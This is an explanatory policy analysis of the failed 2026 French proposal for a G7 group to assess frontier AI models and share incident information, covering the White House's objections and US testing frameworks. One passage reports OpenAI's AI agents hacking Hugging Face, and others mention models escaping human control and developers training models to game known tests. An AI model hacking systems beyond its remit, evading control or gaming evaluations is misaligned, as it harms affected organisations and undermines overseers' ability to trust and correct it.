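# Why the White House rejected the French plan for a G7 frontier AI testing group in 2026

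## What did France ask the G7 to agree to?

In autumn 2026 France, which held the G7 presidency that year, asked the other members to back a high-level group on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The group would have assessed those models and shared information about risks and incidents between governments. The United States would not sign a joint statement, so France published its own summary of the ministers' discussion and the group was not set up. Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026) covered the 4 November hearing at which Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, gave the French Senate's economic affairs committee her account of the failure. Politico reported her remarks along with a reply from an unnamed White House official, who called the plan ill-defined and bureaucratic. *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*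 (Κουνέλη, 2026) summarised the story for Greek readers the next day.

### How the G7 reaches an agreement

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Italy, the United Kingdom and Germany, and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. The group has no formal powers, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model for testing or order a member government to do anything. Its members use it mainly to coordinate their policies and exchange views, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). They can make a promise in the name of the whole group only if every member approves it.

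The G7 presidency rotates among members each year, and France took over on 1 January 2026. *Présidence française du G7* (2026), the French Ministry of the Economy's press kit for the digital ministers' meeting in May, describes the role as putting the country at the centre of setting the group's priorities. The chair can place a subject on the agenda, call ministers together and circulate drafts, but it cannot sign an agreement on behalf of the other members.

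France also had limited time. In June, the government answered a parliamentary question from the deputy Rauch (2026) by saying that France's presidency would run until December and that it meant to keep using it to move decisions forward. The United States takes the chair in 2027, so any group that France had not secured by the end of the year would need an American presidency to take it up. A request to wait was therefore more damaging to France's plan than it might sound.

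The documents issued after G7 meetings differ in how far they commit the members. A joint statement, which ministers often call a declaration, is approved by every member and is usually written in the first person plural. Presidency conclusions, also known as a chair's statement, are a summary that the country in the chair issues on its own authority. They may describe the discussion fairly, but they do not bind the other members or show that any of them, including the United States, has accepted a particular point.

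The texts all use three technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as companies release better ones. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Le Hénanff also used the word for something the Americans were doing themselves, where it may have meant a policy review. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Ministers had a recent example in mind that autumn. L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026) recalls that OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

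### May: a promise to compare methods

The French plan grew out of a meeting of digital and technology ministers in Paris on 29 May. All seven countries, including the United States, attended with the EU and adopted a joint declaration, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The first of the declaration's four priorities was secure AI. The others were the adoption of AI by smaller firms, the resilience and energy use of the digital sector, and the safety of minors online.

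In the G7 declaration, the ministers "recognize" that AI systems may bring "certain risks", such as design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They also say that malicious actors may misuse AI to attack computer systems or develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They want "a pro-innovation approach" to these risks. They add that governments need to understand advanced AI, which is about as close as the text comes to the later French proposal.

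Ministers wrote that they would "initiate discussions under France's G7 presidency" aimed at "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". A risk assessment framework is the procedure a government or company uses to decide which dangers to look for in a model, how to test for them and what result should cause alarm. If two countries use different procedures, a model may pass in one and fail in the other, with no way to tell which result to believe. Making the procedures comparable is useful and would not require any government to reveal what it has found in a particular model.

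The participants the ministers named included the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies that work on testing AI, and the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies. In the same sentence, the ministers said the talks should also promote innovation and drive the adoption of AI, so the comparison of risk methods had a commercial purpose too.

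The ministers also commended the revised reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023. Under the framework, developers voluntarily describe how they follow an international code of conduct. The ministers called it a key platform for making approaches to risk assessment and reporting more coherent.

The ministers' May declaration did not set up a body for AI safety, mention AI incidents, or use the word "frontier". In Paris, the ministers agreed to discuss how their methods compare. Le Hénanff later asked for considerably more when she proposed a group that would assess the most advanced models.

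Le Hénanff seems to have known how little she could expect. CP24 (2026) reported her comments on another part of the declaration, which dealt with AI's energy consumption. She conceded that it would be "highly ambitious" to look for precise and robust action from the United States. She had wanted Washington to recognise that the subject needed discussion at all, which she said it had not done at the start of the talks. Because she was talking about energy, her remarks are only limited evidence of what she expected on AI risk. But the declaration's paragraph on AI risk is also an agreement to discuss, and France spent the rest of the year trying to turn it into an agreement to act.

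### June: the leaders' statement at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June and issued a joint statement on the last day that specifically addressed frontier models. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they promised to "task" regulators, finance officials and cybersecurity specialists with working out how such models could affect labour markets, productivity and financial stability. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes a narrower task, in which finance ministers and central bank governors would examine opportunities and risks in the financial sector. It adds that the risks of frontier models require financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate.

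"Task" is stronger than "initiate discussions" because it gives somebody an assignment. But the assignment went to the people who look after banks and networks, and it concerned the effects of frontier models on the economy. A central bank can study how a powerful model might affect financial stability without testing the model.

The immediate reason for choosing finance and cybersecurity was Mythos, a model that the American AI company Anthropic had built to find software flaws so that defenders could repair them. Cybersecurity experts feared that it could just as well speed up attacks, techpartner.news reported. Days before the summit, the Trump administration had told Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its most advanced models, and the leaders at Evian also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, linked safety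 and access in her remarks, saying that Europe and the United States had to be strong partners on AI and that it was in their common interest for citizens and companies to be able to use the best models with confidence, B.T. reported.

At the Evian summit in June, the United States signed a text on frontier models that called for sharing information about their risks, at least among regulators, banks and companies. Its refusal of the French plan in the autumn therefore cannot have been an objection to all joint G7 language on the subject. Something in the later text, or in the months between, led to the refusal.

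The heads of the AI companies were also at Evian, as Associated Press reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Li (2026) wrote in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that the companies said frontier AI needs global rules, but that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States.

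In a forum, the United States would be one participant among several, though a large one, while in a coalition under American leadership it would have the main say over what the others did and probably over what they saw. The high-level group France then proposed was closer to Altman's idea, although it was limited to the G7. The United States would have belonged to it on the same footing as Italy or Canada.

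### September: a Canadian version

Le Hénanff told the Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to get the G7 countries to commit to the high-level group. The first was probably the one that Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, described to reporters on 22 September, since the month and the participants match.

Solomon said he and his G7 counterparts had discussed something more ambitious than a working group, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release to make sure they were fit for purpose. The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had said the week before that it would be sensible to create an AI safety board on that model. L'Écho de Laval noted that nobody had set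 up or announced such an institution at that point.

The timing helps explain the ambition. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had just said that the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the heads of some of the largest AI companies had then said that development should slow down. The ministers had been discussing comparability in May, but by September at least one was talking publicly about pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body evaluates a model before the public can use it.

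The Canadian board and the French group should be treated as separate proposals. Both involve evaluating frontier models, and ministers may well have discussed them around the same time. But the Financial Stability Board is a standing institution, while Le Hénanff spoke of a high-level working group, which could be little more than senior officials who meet regularly. Testing every model before release also requires a body that can get unreleased models from companies, whereas exchanging information about incidents does not.

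### October: the group as an option

The technology ministers met again on 20 October, this time in a videoconference hosted by Le Hénanff's ministry. They discussed AI security and the protection of young people online. Only the G7 and the OECD took part in the discussion of AI security, while Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined them to discuss protecting young people.

France then published presidency conclusions on AI security. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of them, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation. Like the May declaration, the conclusions begin with the benefits of AI, in similar terms, but they now address frontier models specifically and go further on risks. Besides cybersecurity problems and misuse by malicious actors, they include unintended behaviour by a model that could lead to a loss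 of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably correct or stop the system.

The French presidency states as its own view that frontier models cross borders in their development, use and effects, so their risks are global by nature. The whole French plan rests on this premise, since purely national risks would hardly need a G7 group. Other passages report what the ministers discussed, including measures that developers could take at every stage of a model's life, even before it goes on the market, and the need for a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding risks and incidents and sharing information about them. These passages would have counted as commitments in a joint statement, but this document is only the chair's record of the discussion.

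The passage on the high-level group is worded even more cautiously, and neither the Japanese nor the Greek version describes an agreement to create one. In the Japanese version, the members were able to consider several possible ways of strengthening coordination, building on existing G7 channels, including a dedicated high-level group. In Κουνέλη's Greek version, the ministers examined the possibility of closer coordination and of such a group.

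According to 春夏冬, the option had a particular purpose. The group would make it easier for the different strands of G7 work to coordinate, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI cut across several of them. A footnote names four existing channels:

- a working group on digital and technology policy
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies
- a group of cyber experts from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks
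- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which under the French presidency belongs to the foreign ministers' side

France seems to have had a coordination problem in mind. If a company discovered that its newest model could break into banking software, cybersecurity agencies would want to know how the attack worked, financial supervisors would want to know which banks were exposed, and diplomats might have to deal with a hostile government already using the model. Each of these groups has its own channel in the G7. A high-level group could have brought them together quickly, and it might have been the only place where somebody was responsible for the whole problem.

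In the conclusions, France suggested that the technical work draw on existing national institutions and international organisations, in voluntary collaboration with developers and independent experts. It listed the measurement network and the Hiroshima reporting framework from the May declaration, the OECD's working party on AI governance, and several standards organisations. Japan had reason to like this approach. Its minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing and stressed the Hiroshima process. 春夏冬 argues that a new international body would have led countries to compete over its design and leadership, while building on existing work let Japan contribute a framework it already runs.

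Le Hénanff and her own presidency's conclusions describe the group differently. She told French senators that it would assess the safety of the most advanced models and exchange information about their risks and incidents. The conclusions describe it as an optional way to coordinate existing channels, and seem to leave the testing to others. The two descriptions are compatible if "assess" meant that senior officials would pool and judge the results of tests run by national institutes. Alternatively, Le Hénanff may have described what she had asked for, while the conclusions record what remained after discussion with the Americans. Which explanation is right matters for judging the White House's complaint that the plan lacked definition.

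By the time of the Senate hearing, Le Hénanff had stopped presenting the group as something the G7 was about to adopt. She said the United States was not prepared at that stage to issue a joint statement with the other six countries. She proposed reopening the talks in December, the last month of France's G7 presidency.

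## What reasons did the White House give?

Coverage of the refusal gives three reasons, from two people. Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the Americans wanted the other members to wait for the results of a US evaluation. An unnamed White House official called the plan ill-defined and bureaucratic, and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced in October, as the American way of handling the subject.

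In the coverage, these reasons come only from one anonymous American official, though the White House or the State Department may have put out a statement that reporters did not pick up. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, reported that Trump publicly called in September for leaving AI "exactly where it is". He was talking about AI in general, so the remark is evidence of the mood in Washington but not of why his administration rejected this plan.

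Both explanations also come mainly through Politico. Κουνέλη was summarising Politico's story, so the agreement between the two articles is not a second confirmation. Molierac (2026), in *Souveraineté et emplois*, independently confirms the date and subject of the Senate hearing, but Politico is still the main source for what Le Hénanff said there about the Americans.

Translation adds some uncertainty. Le Hénanff spoke in French, Politico reported her remarks to an international readership, and Κουνέλη translated that report into Greek. The general meaning should still be accurate, but any argument that depends on a single word would need support from the Senate's own video or minutes.

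### The request to wait

Le Hénanff told the senators that her attempt had failed because the United States had chosen to follow its own approach. She said the Americans had declined a joint statement for the time being and had asked for time to get results from their own evaluation.

Taken at face value, this is a postponement, and there is a sensible case for it. A government that is still working out how dangerous the newest models are might want to see its own findings before it commits to a shared way of assessing those models. It might decide that the G7 needs a stronger group than France proposed if the findings are alarming, or only a few phone calls between officials if they are reassuring.

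The reported request for more time had no end date. At least in Κουνέλη's account, Le Hénanff did not tell the senators who was carrying out the evaluation, when it would finish or what result would satisfy Washington. A negotiator who wanted to reject the proposal without a quarrel might also have asked for more time, and outsiders cannot tell whether the request was sincere until the results arrive.

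The request fits how the White House was behaving that autumn. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late September it wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, could test them. This makes it more believable that the Americans also asked France to wait while they went first, but it is no evidence that they meant to join the group afterwards.

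It is also unclear exactly what the Americans refused. Le Hénanff said they were unwilling to issue a joint statement, which is slightly different from being unwilling to join a group. The United States had approved the G7 declaration in May and the leaders' text in June. It may have objected only to the passage about the group, in which case France could have cut that passage and tried to get everyone to approve the rest. The White House official's comments fit this explanation, since they addressed only the proposed group. Le Hénanff's account better fits the possibility that the United States objected to any joint text before its evaluation was finished, in which case cutting the passage would have achieved nothing.

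The French minister's account has some credibility because she ran the talks and spoke in public, where the Americans could have contradicted her. France's decision to publish conclusions in its own name also supports her on the main fact, that there was no joint statement. But her explanation for the refusal is second-hand, since she was reporting what the Americans had told France. She also had an interest in presenting the refusal as a delay, because she wanted to reopen the talks in December, and that is easier with a partner who has asked for time than with one who thinks the idea is bad. In her reported testimony, she did not mention any American criticism of the plan's design, which would have reflected on her own ministry. In the remarks reported, the official neither confirmed nor disputed the request to wait.

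### The complaint about the design

The White House official made two complaints: the French government had not clearly defined the responsibilities of its proposed body for cooperation on AI, and the administration was concerned that the proposal would create unnecessary bureaucracy.

The complaint about responsibilities concerns the draft. Whether or not the complaint was fair, France could have answered it by specifying who would sit in the group, what information they would exchange, how often they would meet and whether they could ask companies for anything. Negotiators routinely deal with such objections.

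The complaint about bureaucracy is a prediction about what the group would become. A clearer text might not have helped, and might even have made things worse. A group with a precise duty to assess every new frontier model would need technical staff, secure ways of handling company secrets and a timetable, while a loosely defined group of senior officials who call each other in an emergency would need very little. To answer both White House complaints, France would have had to make the group's job clearer while keeping the group small.

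Any new committee creates some bureaucracy, and governments accept it when they want the work done. The official's objection to "unnecessary" bureaucracy therefore makes sense only if the work was not worth doing or somebody else was already doing it. The reference to the Super Intelligence Force suggests that the official meant the latter.

The two sides may have had different things in mind. In Κουνέλη's Greek, Le Hénanff calls the proposal a working group, while the official uses a word closer to "agency" or "body". If the original remarks differed in the same way, the official was criticising something more permanent than what Le Hénanff described to the senators. However, the difference may come from the translation, so it is weak evidence.

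The official's remarks are valuable as the only direct American explanation in the coverage. But the official is unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell which office they worked in or whether they had taken part in the talks with France. The remarks also look like a prepared answer to a press enquiry, since they move from criticism of the French plan to praise for one of the president's own projects. They are probably a good guide to how the administration wanted to explain itself in public, but a weaker one to what its negotiators told the French in October.

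### The American alternative

The Super Intelligence Force gets its name from Trump's attempt to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". He began promoting the new term in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly in late September and ordered federal agencies to adopt it a week later, Κουνέλη writes. The White House official described the force as a way to bring the public sector and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of AI models.

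The official seems to have mentioned the force to suggest that it made a G7 group redundant, though they do not argue this in the reported remarks. If so, that reasoning has a gap, because the force connects the American government with companies, whereas the French group would have connected governments with each other. If an American model malfunctioned and put Italian hospitals at risk, the force might help the White House find out from the company what had gone wrong, but someone would still have to inform the Italian government.

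So the argument works only if the other governments do not need this information or can get it from Washington through existing channels. The official is not reported as making either claim. The gap may also have seemed smaller to American officials than to French ones. The leading American companies build many of the most advanced models, so an arrangement between those companies and their own government already gives the United States much of what it would want from an international group, while France gets nothing from it unless the Americans decide to share.

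Le Hénanff held her first ministerial meeting on the plan in September, and Trump did not announce the force until October. If the Americans were already reluctant at the September meeting, the force cannot have been the reason, although it may have made them more reluctant before the ministers met again on 20 October.

An older policy could explain earlier American reluctance. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official had said Washington would press the G20, a larger group of major economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies. A G7 group for sharing information might not have overseen anyone, so that policy did not automatically rule out the French plan. Still, the White House was arguing against new international bodies before it had its own task force to offer as an alternative.

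Le Hénanff's testimony partly supports this reason. She blamed the failure on the United States' decision to follow its own approach, which is close to what the official implied by pointing to the force. This is the only explanation that appears, in some form, in both accounts. Only Le Hénanff reported the request to wait, and the complaint about the design came from the official alone.

### Can all three be true?

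Each reason implies a different response if France had come back with a better draft, such as a two-page text that named the participants, limited them to exchanging reports of AI incidents and gave them no staff. If the design was the obstacle, the United States should have been willing to sign. If the administration was waiting for its evaluation, its answer would have depended on whether the evaluation was finished and what it had found. If the administration believed that its own task force was enough, it would have refused again, however good the draft was.

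The request to wait is consistent with the complaint about the design, since a government can want both more time and a better text. It is harder to reconcile with the view that an American task force makes the group unnecessary, because then there is nothing to wait for. Those two reasons would be consistent if the evaluation was meant to show whether the American arrangements were good enough on their own, but neither Le Hénanff nor the official is reported to have suggested that.

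Different people in the administration may also have given different answers. The officials dealing with France may have sincerely wanted more time when the White House had already decided. Or they may have known that the answer was no and put it more gently to an ally, leaving the White House to be blunter when a reporter asked. The public evidence does not show which happened.

France had reason to try again if the White House had only postponed the plan, but to start working without the Americans if it had rejected the plan in principle. Le Hénanff allowed for both possibilities by proposing the December talks and telling the senators that France would press ahead with other Europeans in the meantime.

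## Which American evaluation was France told to wait for?

According to Κουνέλη, Le Hénanff told the senators that the Americans had asked France to wait for the results of "their own evaluation". She could have meant American agencies' tests of particular new models, a trial run of the testing process itself, which the administration had finished designing only in August, or a policy review in which officials would decide how much international cooperation they wanted. The difference mattered to France in practice because a model test can be over in weeks, but the president decides how long a policy review lasts.

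The Greek article uses the noun *αξιολόγηση*, presumably a translation of the French *évaluation*. The French word fits all three possibilities, so it can't show which one was meant. About six weeks before the hearing, *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) used it for independent testing of new models. But French senators also know it in another sense, because the constitution gives Parliament the job of evaluating public policies.

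The wording makes some kind of model testing slightly more likely than a policy review. Κουνέλη uses the same noun for the American evaluation and for the proposed group's job, and "their own" seems to contrast the two. On that reading, France offered a joint evaluation of models, and the Americans replied that they were already doing one themselves. However, the sentence about the group is Κουνέλη's paraphrase, and only the sentence about waiting quotes the minister, Le Hénanff, who may not have used the same word for both. A firmer answer has to come from what the American government was evaluating that autumn.

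### The testing office at the Commerce Department

Until June 2026, an American evaluation would fairly clearly have meant one by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that was the government's main tester of AI models. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name.

In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It already had agreements from 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities. Together, the agreements allowed the civilian office to test models from five of the main American developers before release, continue assessing them afterwards and carry out related research.

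CAISI also published some of its work where an ally could find it. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites two CAISI evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one from September 2025 and the other from 1 May 2026. Both concerned a foreign rival, though, and Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised them for steering American businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. They do not show that CAISI was equally willing to publish unflattering findings about an American model.

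Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reported that within days of the May announcement, CAISI staff had to take down the web page about the new agreements, and nobody told them why. The administration was arguing about whether the government should formally review new models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had said the White House was studying a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning that a model would need official approval as a medicine does. Other officials, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, quickly played this down. Hassett then said nobody wanted a "giant new bureaucracy" to approve AI.

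Officials also disagreed about whether the testing should happen at Commerce or in the national security agencies. The choice depends partly on what the tests are for. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the real problem was not what American companies did, because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. If Sacks was right, testing an American model is mainly useful for learning early what attackers will soon be able to do, and the people who defend government networks most need the results. They would have little reason to publish them. A tester who worries about the American model itself has more reason to share the results with the public and with foreign governments whose citizens will use the model.

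### What the June order changed

The national security side won most of this argument. Trump had planned to sign a broader executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects", as Mitchell reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The change reportedly followed calls from Sacks and technology executives. An earlier draft had reportedly given the government 90 days to review a model, but the order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

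The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the main work to three bodies:

- the Treasury
- the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks

Trump gave them 60 days to build a classified set of standard tests to measure how good a model is at cyber operations, and a voluntary framework under which developers could bring their models to the government before release. The Commerce Department kept only a consulting role, through the director of the standards institute that houses CAISI. The order does not name CAISI.

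A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

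This was the background to Budd's letter of 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI continue its work and publish where possible. Budd took the order to mean that the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording is less clear. Under it, the director decides which models the framework covers, and the agencies share assessments "as appropriate". Neither Budd's reading nor the order's text includes foreign governments among the recipients.

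By the summer, "the American evaluation" could have meant CAISI's continuing tests or the new classified ones. Both sets of results were now hard for outsiders to see.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

The 60 days ended on 1 August, and the White House announced that it had finished the framework on that date, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Three days later, officials discussed it in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the document as a draft and was not sure it was final. Some details may therefore have changed after the official completion date.

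GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises what White House officials told the companies: they planned to review only closed models, whose developers do not publish the underlying code. Most of the leading American products are closed, so the rule covers the models that other G7 governments were most anxious about. But it excludes DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek releases them openly. CAISI's public evaluations of those models were the only kind of American evaluation that allies had been able to read.

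The administration did not intend to publish the framework. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Allies would have to guess how it worked. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the tests themselves secret is defensible, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well on them, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help an attacker. Secrecy is much harder to defend for the rules about who gets access, for how long, and who decides.

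Americans who wanted to read the rules had little success. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. Later that month a coalition wrote to the administration about publishing the rules. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute.

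The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement later that month. But around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the nonprofit and declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Le Hénanff's Senate hearing followed days later.

### How one model moves through the system

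Suppose an American company is about to finish a closed model that is very good at finding security holes in software. The company can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. Government testers measure those abilities with the classified benchmark. The NSA's director then decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

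If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules protecting confidentiality and trade secrets. Under Trump's order, those days are counted back from the date the company plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts usually count them back from the public release. The government and the company choose these partners together, and their early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

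If the government received the model on 1 October, it could have it to itself until the end of the month. The chosen partners might then spend a few weeks using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and the public might get it in late November or December. The government could therefore have the model much more than 30 days before the public. The order does not let officials refuse release, since Trump expressly ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement.

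The company and some researchers may learn how the model scored. A foreign government is not part of this sequence unless the Americans select it as a trusted partner. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The EU declined to comment, and the British government did not reply. A trusted partner would get early use of the model but not the NSA's assessment of it, so it would have to do its own tests.

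The benchmark also covers only part of what France wanted the G7 to examine. It measures cyber capabilities, whereas the French presidency's October conclusions also mentioned models that behave in unintended ways and escape human control. CAISI's agreements with developers are broad enough to cover those risks, but CAISI was no longer publishing its findings.

The framework was not ready that summer, so the models companies released went through improvised versions of this process. Forlini recounts that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

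The Anthropic case makes the framework's voluntary status less reassuring for developers. A company may be free to stay out, but it knows that the government can still use export controls. The case also suggests that an American evaluation can end in a negotiation about safeguards. The result may be a changed product, with no report to send to the French government.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

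In the last days of September, a few weeks before the G7 ministers' October videoconference, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and announced that they had also signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the industry as effectively policing itself under the accord. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), the accord came out of discussions about the companies' responsibilities to the public. Neither account mentions government tests whose results France could wait for. If the companies promised to check their own models, France would have been waiting for them as much as for Washington.

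On 29 September Trump also signed his order on the new terminology, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence". Trump gave the science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send Congress proposed legislative wording, apparently for an updated definition. A legal definition can determine which systems a law applies to, so this work could eventually affect what the government tests.

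Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October, a date that CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) confirms. The published accounts name the same four people:

| Member | Government post |
|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer at the Pentagon |
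| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |

The Associated Press says Clayton leads the task force, while Open Magazine describes all four as a leadership team. The two accounts are compatible if Clayton chairs the team, and both say the group reports to Trump and Wiles.

According to Trump's announcement, the force coordinates the federal government's effort to keep America ahead in the technology and to protect Americans' interests. It also deals with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Neither report lists testing models or dealing with foreign governments among its tasks. The White House official who answered Politico described the force as serving the safe deployment of models. It may have taken on a role in testing after the announcement, or the official may have meant that it coordinates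 the agencies that test models.

None of the four comes from the Treasury, CISA or the Commerce Department, and Cairncross is not a member, so the people who designed the June process are largely missing from the new body. The NSA is more closely connected to it, since the agency is part of the Pentagon and of the intelligence community that Clayton oversees. But the announcement left open whether the force would take over the August framework, supervise it or leave it alone.

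The ministers met for the second time only 16 days later. By then, an American negotiator might have had trouble saying which part of the government was responsible for "the evaluation", and asking for time would have been a natural response. This explanation is speculative, but it doesn't assume that anyone acted in bad faith.

### When would France have got an answer?

If Le Hénanff meant tests of particular models, the results should have come fairly soon. In late September, the White House had demanded the first look at new OpenAI and Anthropic models, so she could have meant those. If the government had received one on the day of the October meeting, its early access, which is limited to 30 days, would have ended on 19 November, in time for the talks she wanted to reopen in December. But nobody has to finish a report within the 30 days, and testing can continue after release.

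France might not have seen the result either. The benchmark is classified, and no published findings from it appear in coverage of the framework. The last reported decision on disclosure was a refusal to release the documents Protect Democracy had requested. American officials could still have briefed allies privately, but the NSA works most closely with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Of the other G7 members, Britain and Canada belong to that alliance, while France, Germany, Italy and Japan do not, so a briefing through that channel would not have included France.

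A trial of the new process would be a better reason for delay. The framework was less than 12 weeks old when the ministers met in October, and few models can have gone through it. Before discussing an international version, officials might reasonably have wanted to learn whether 30 days was long enough, whether companies cooperated and whether the threshold picked out the right models. France would have wanted to know this too, because a group that relied on national testers would depend heavily on how the American tester worked.

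Yet Trump set the agencies a deadline for building the framework but none for reporting on how well it performed, so the trial could continue for as long as new models kept arriving. Its findings would also be difficult to share, because a useful account of its failures would reveal rules that the White House was withholding from its own citizens. The Americans could have offered a summary or shown the other ministers the text in confidence, but there is no report that they did either.

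The main reason to think France was told to wait for a policy review is the timing. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force between the September and October meetings, and a new task force usually begins by reviewing what the government already does. It had no reported deadline for such a review. The only fixed date that autumn was 28 November, when the legislative wording was due, and the only connection between that work and the French plan is that the wording would have been ready by December.

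A policy review would have had one advantage for France over a model test or a trial of the framework. The United States would eventually have had to tell the other six G7 members whether it would work with them on AI safety, whereas it could finish a test or trial without telling anyone abroad what it had found.

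## Was the plan ill-defined, and would it have added bureaucracy?

Before governments can assess AI models together, they have to settle who belongs to the group, which models it covers, whether it sees them before the public does, and who runs the tests. They also have to decide who may read the results, who pays, and what happens when a test finds something dangerous. The table compares these questions with France's October conclusions, as 春夏冬 reports them, to check the White House official's complaint that the group's responsibilities were unclear.

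| Question | What France wrote in the conclusions | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | A group within the G7; nothing on which ministries or how senior the officials | Partly |
| Which models count? | "Frontier AI models", including systems built on them; no threshold | No |
| Access before or after release? | Developers could take safety measures at both stages; nothing on when governments get access | No |
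| Who runs the tests? | National institutes and international bodies, with developers and independent experts taking part voluntarily | Mostly |
| Who may see the results? | A general need to share information on risks and incidents; no rules on secrecy | No |
| Staff and budget? | Nothing, beyond building on existing G7 channels | No |
| What if a test finds danger? | The group would help the G7's different strands coordinate; no steps or deadlines | Partly |

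The plan was ill-defined, judging by its public text. France had a reasonable answer on who would do the technical work but left most other questions open.

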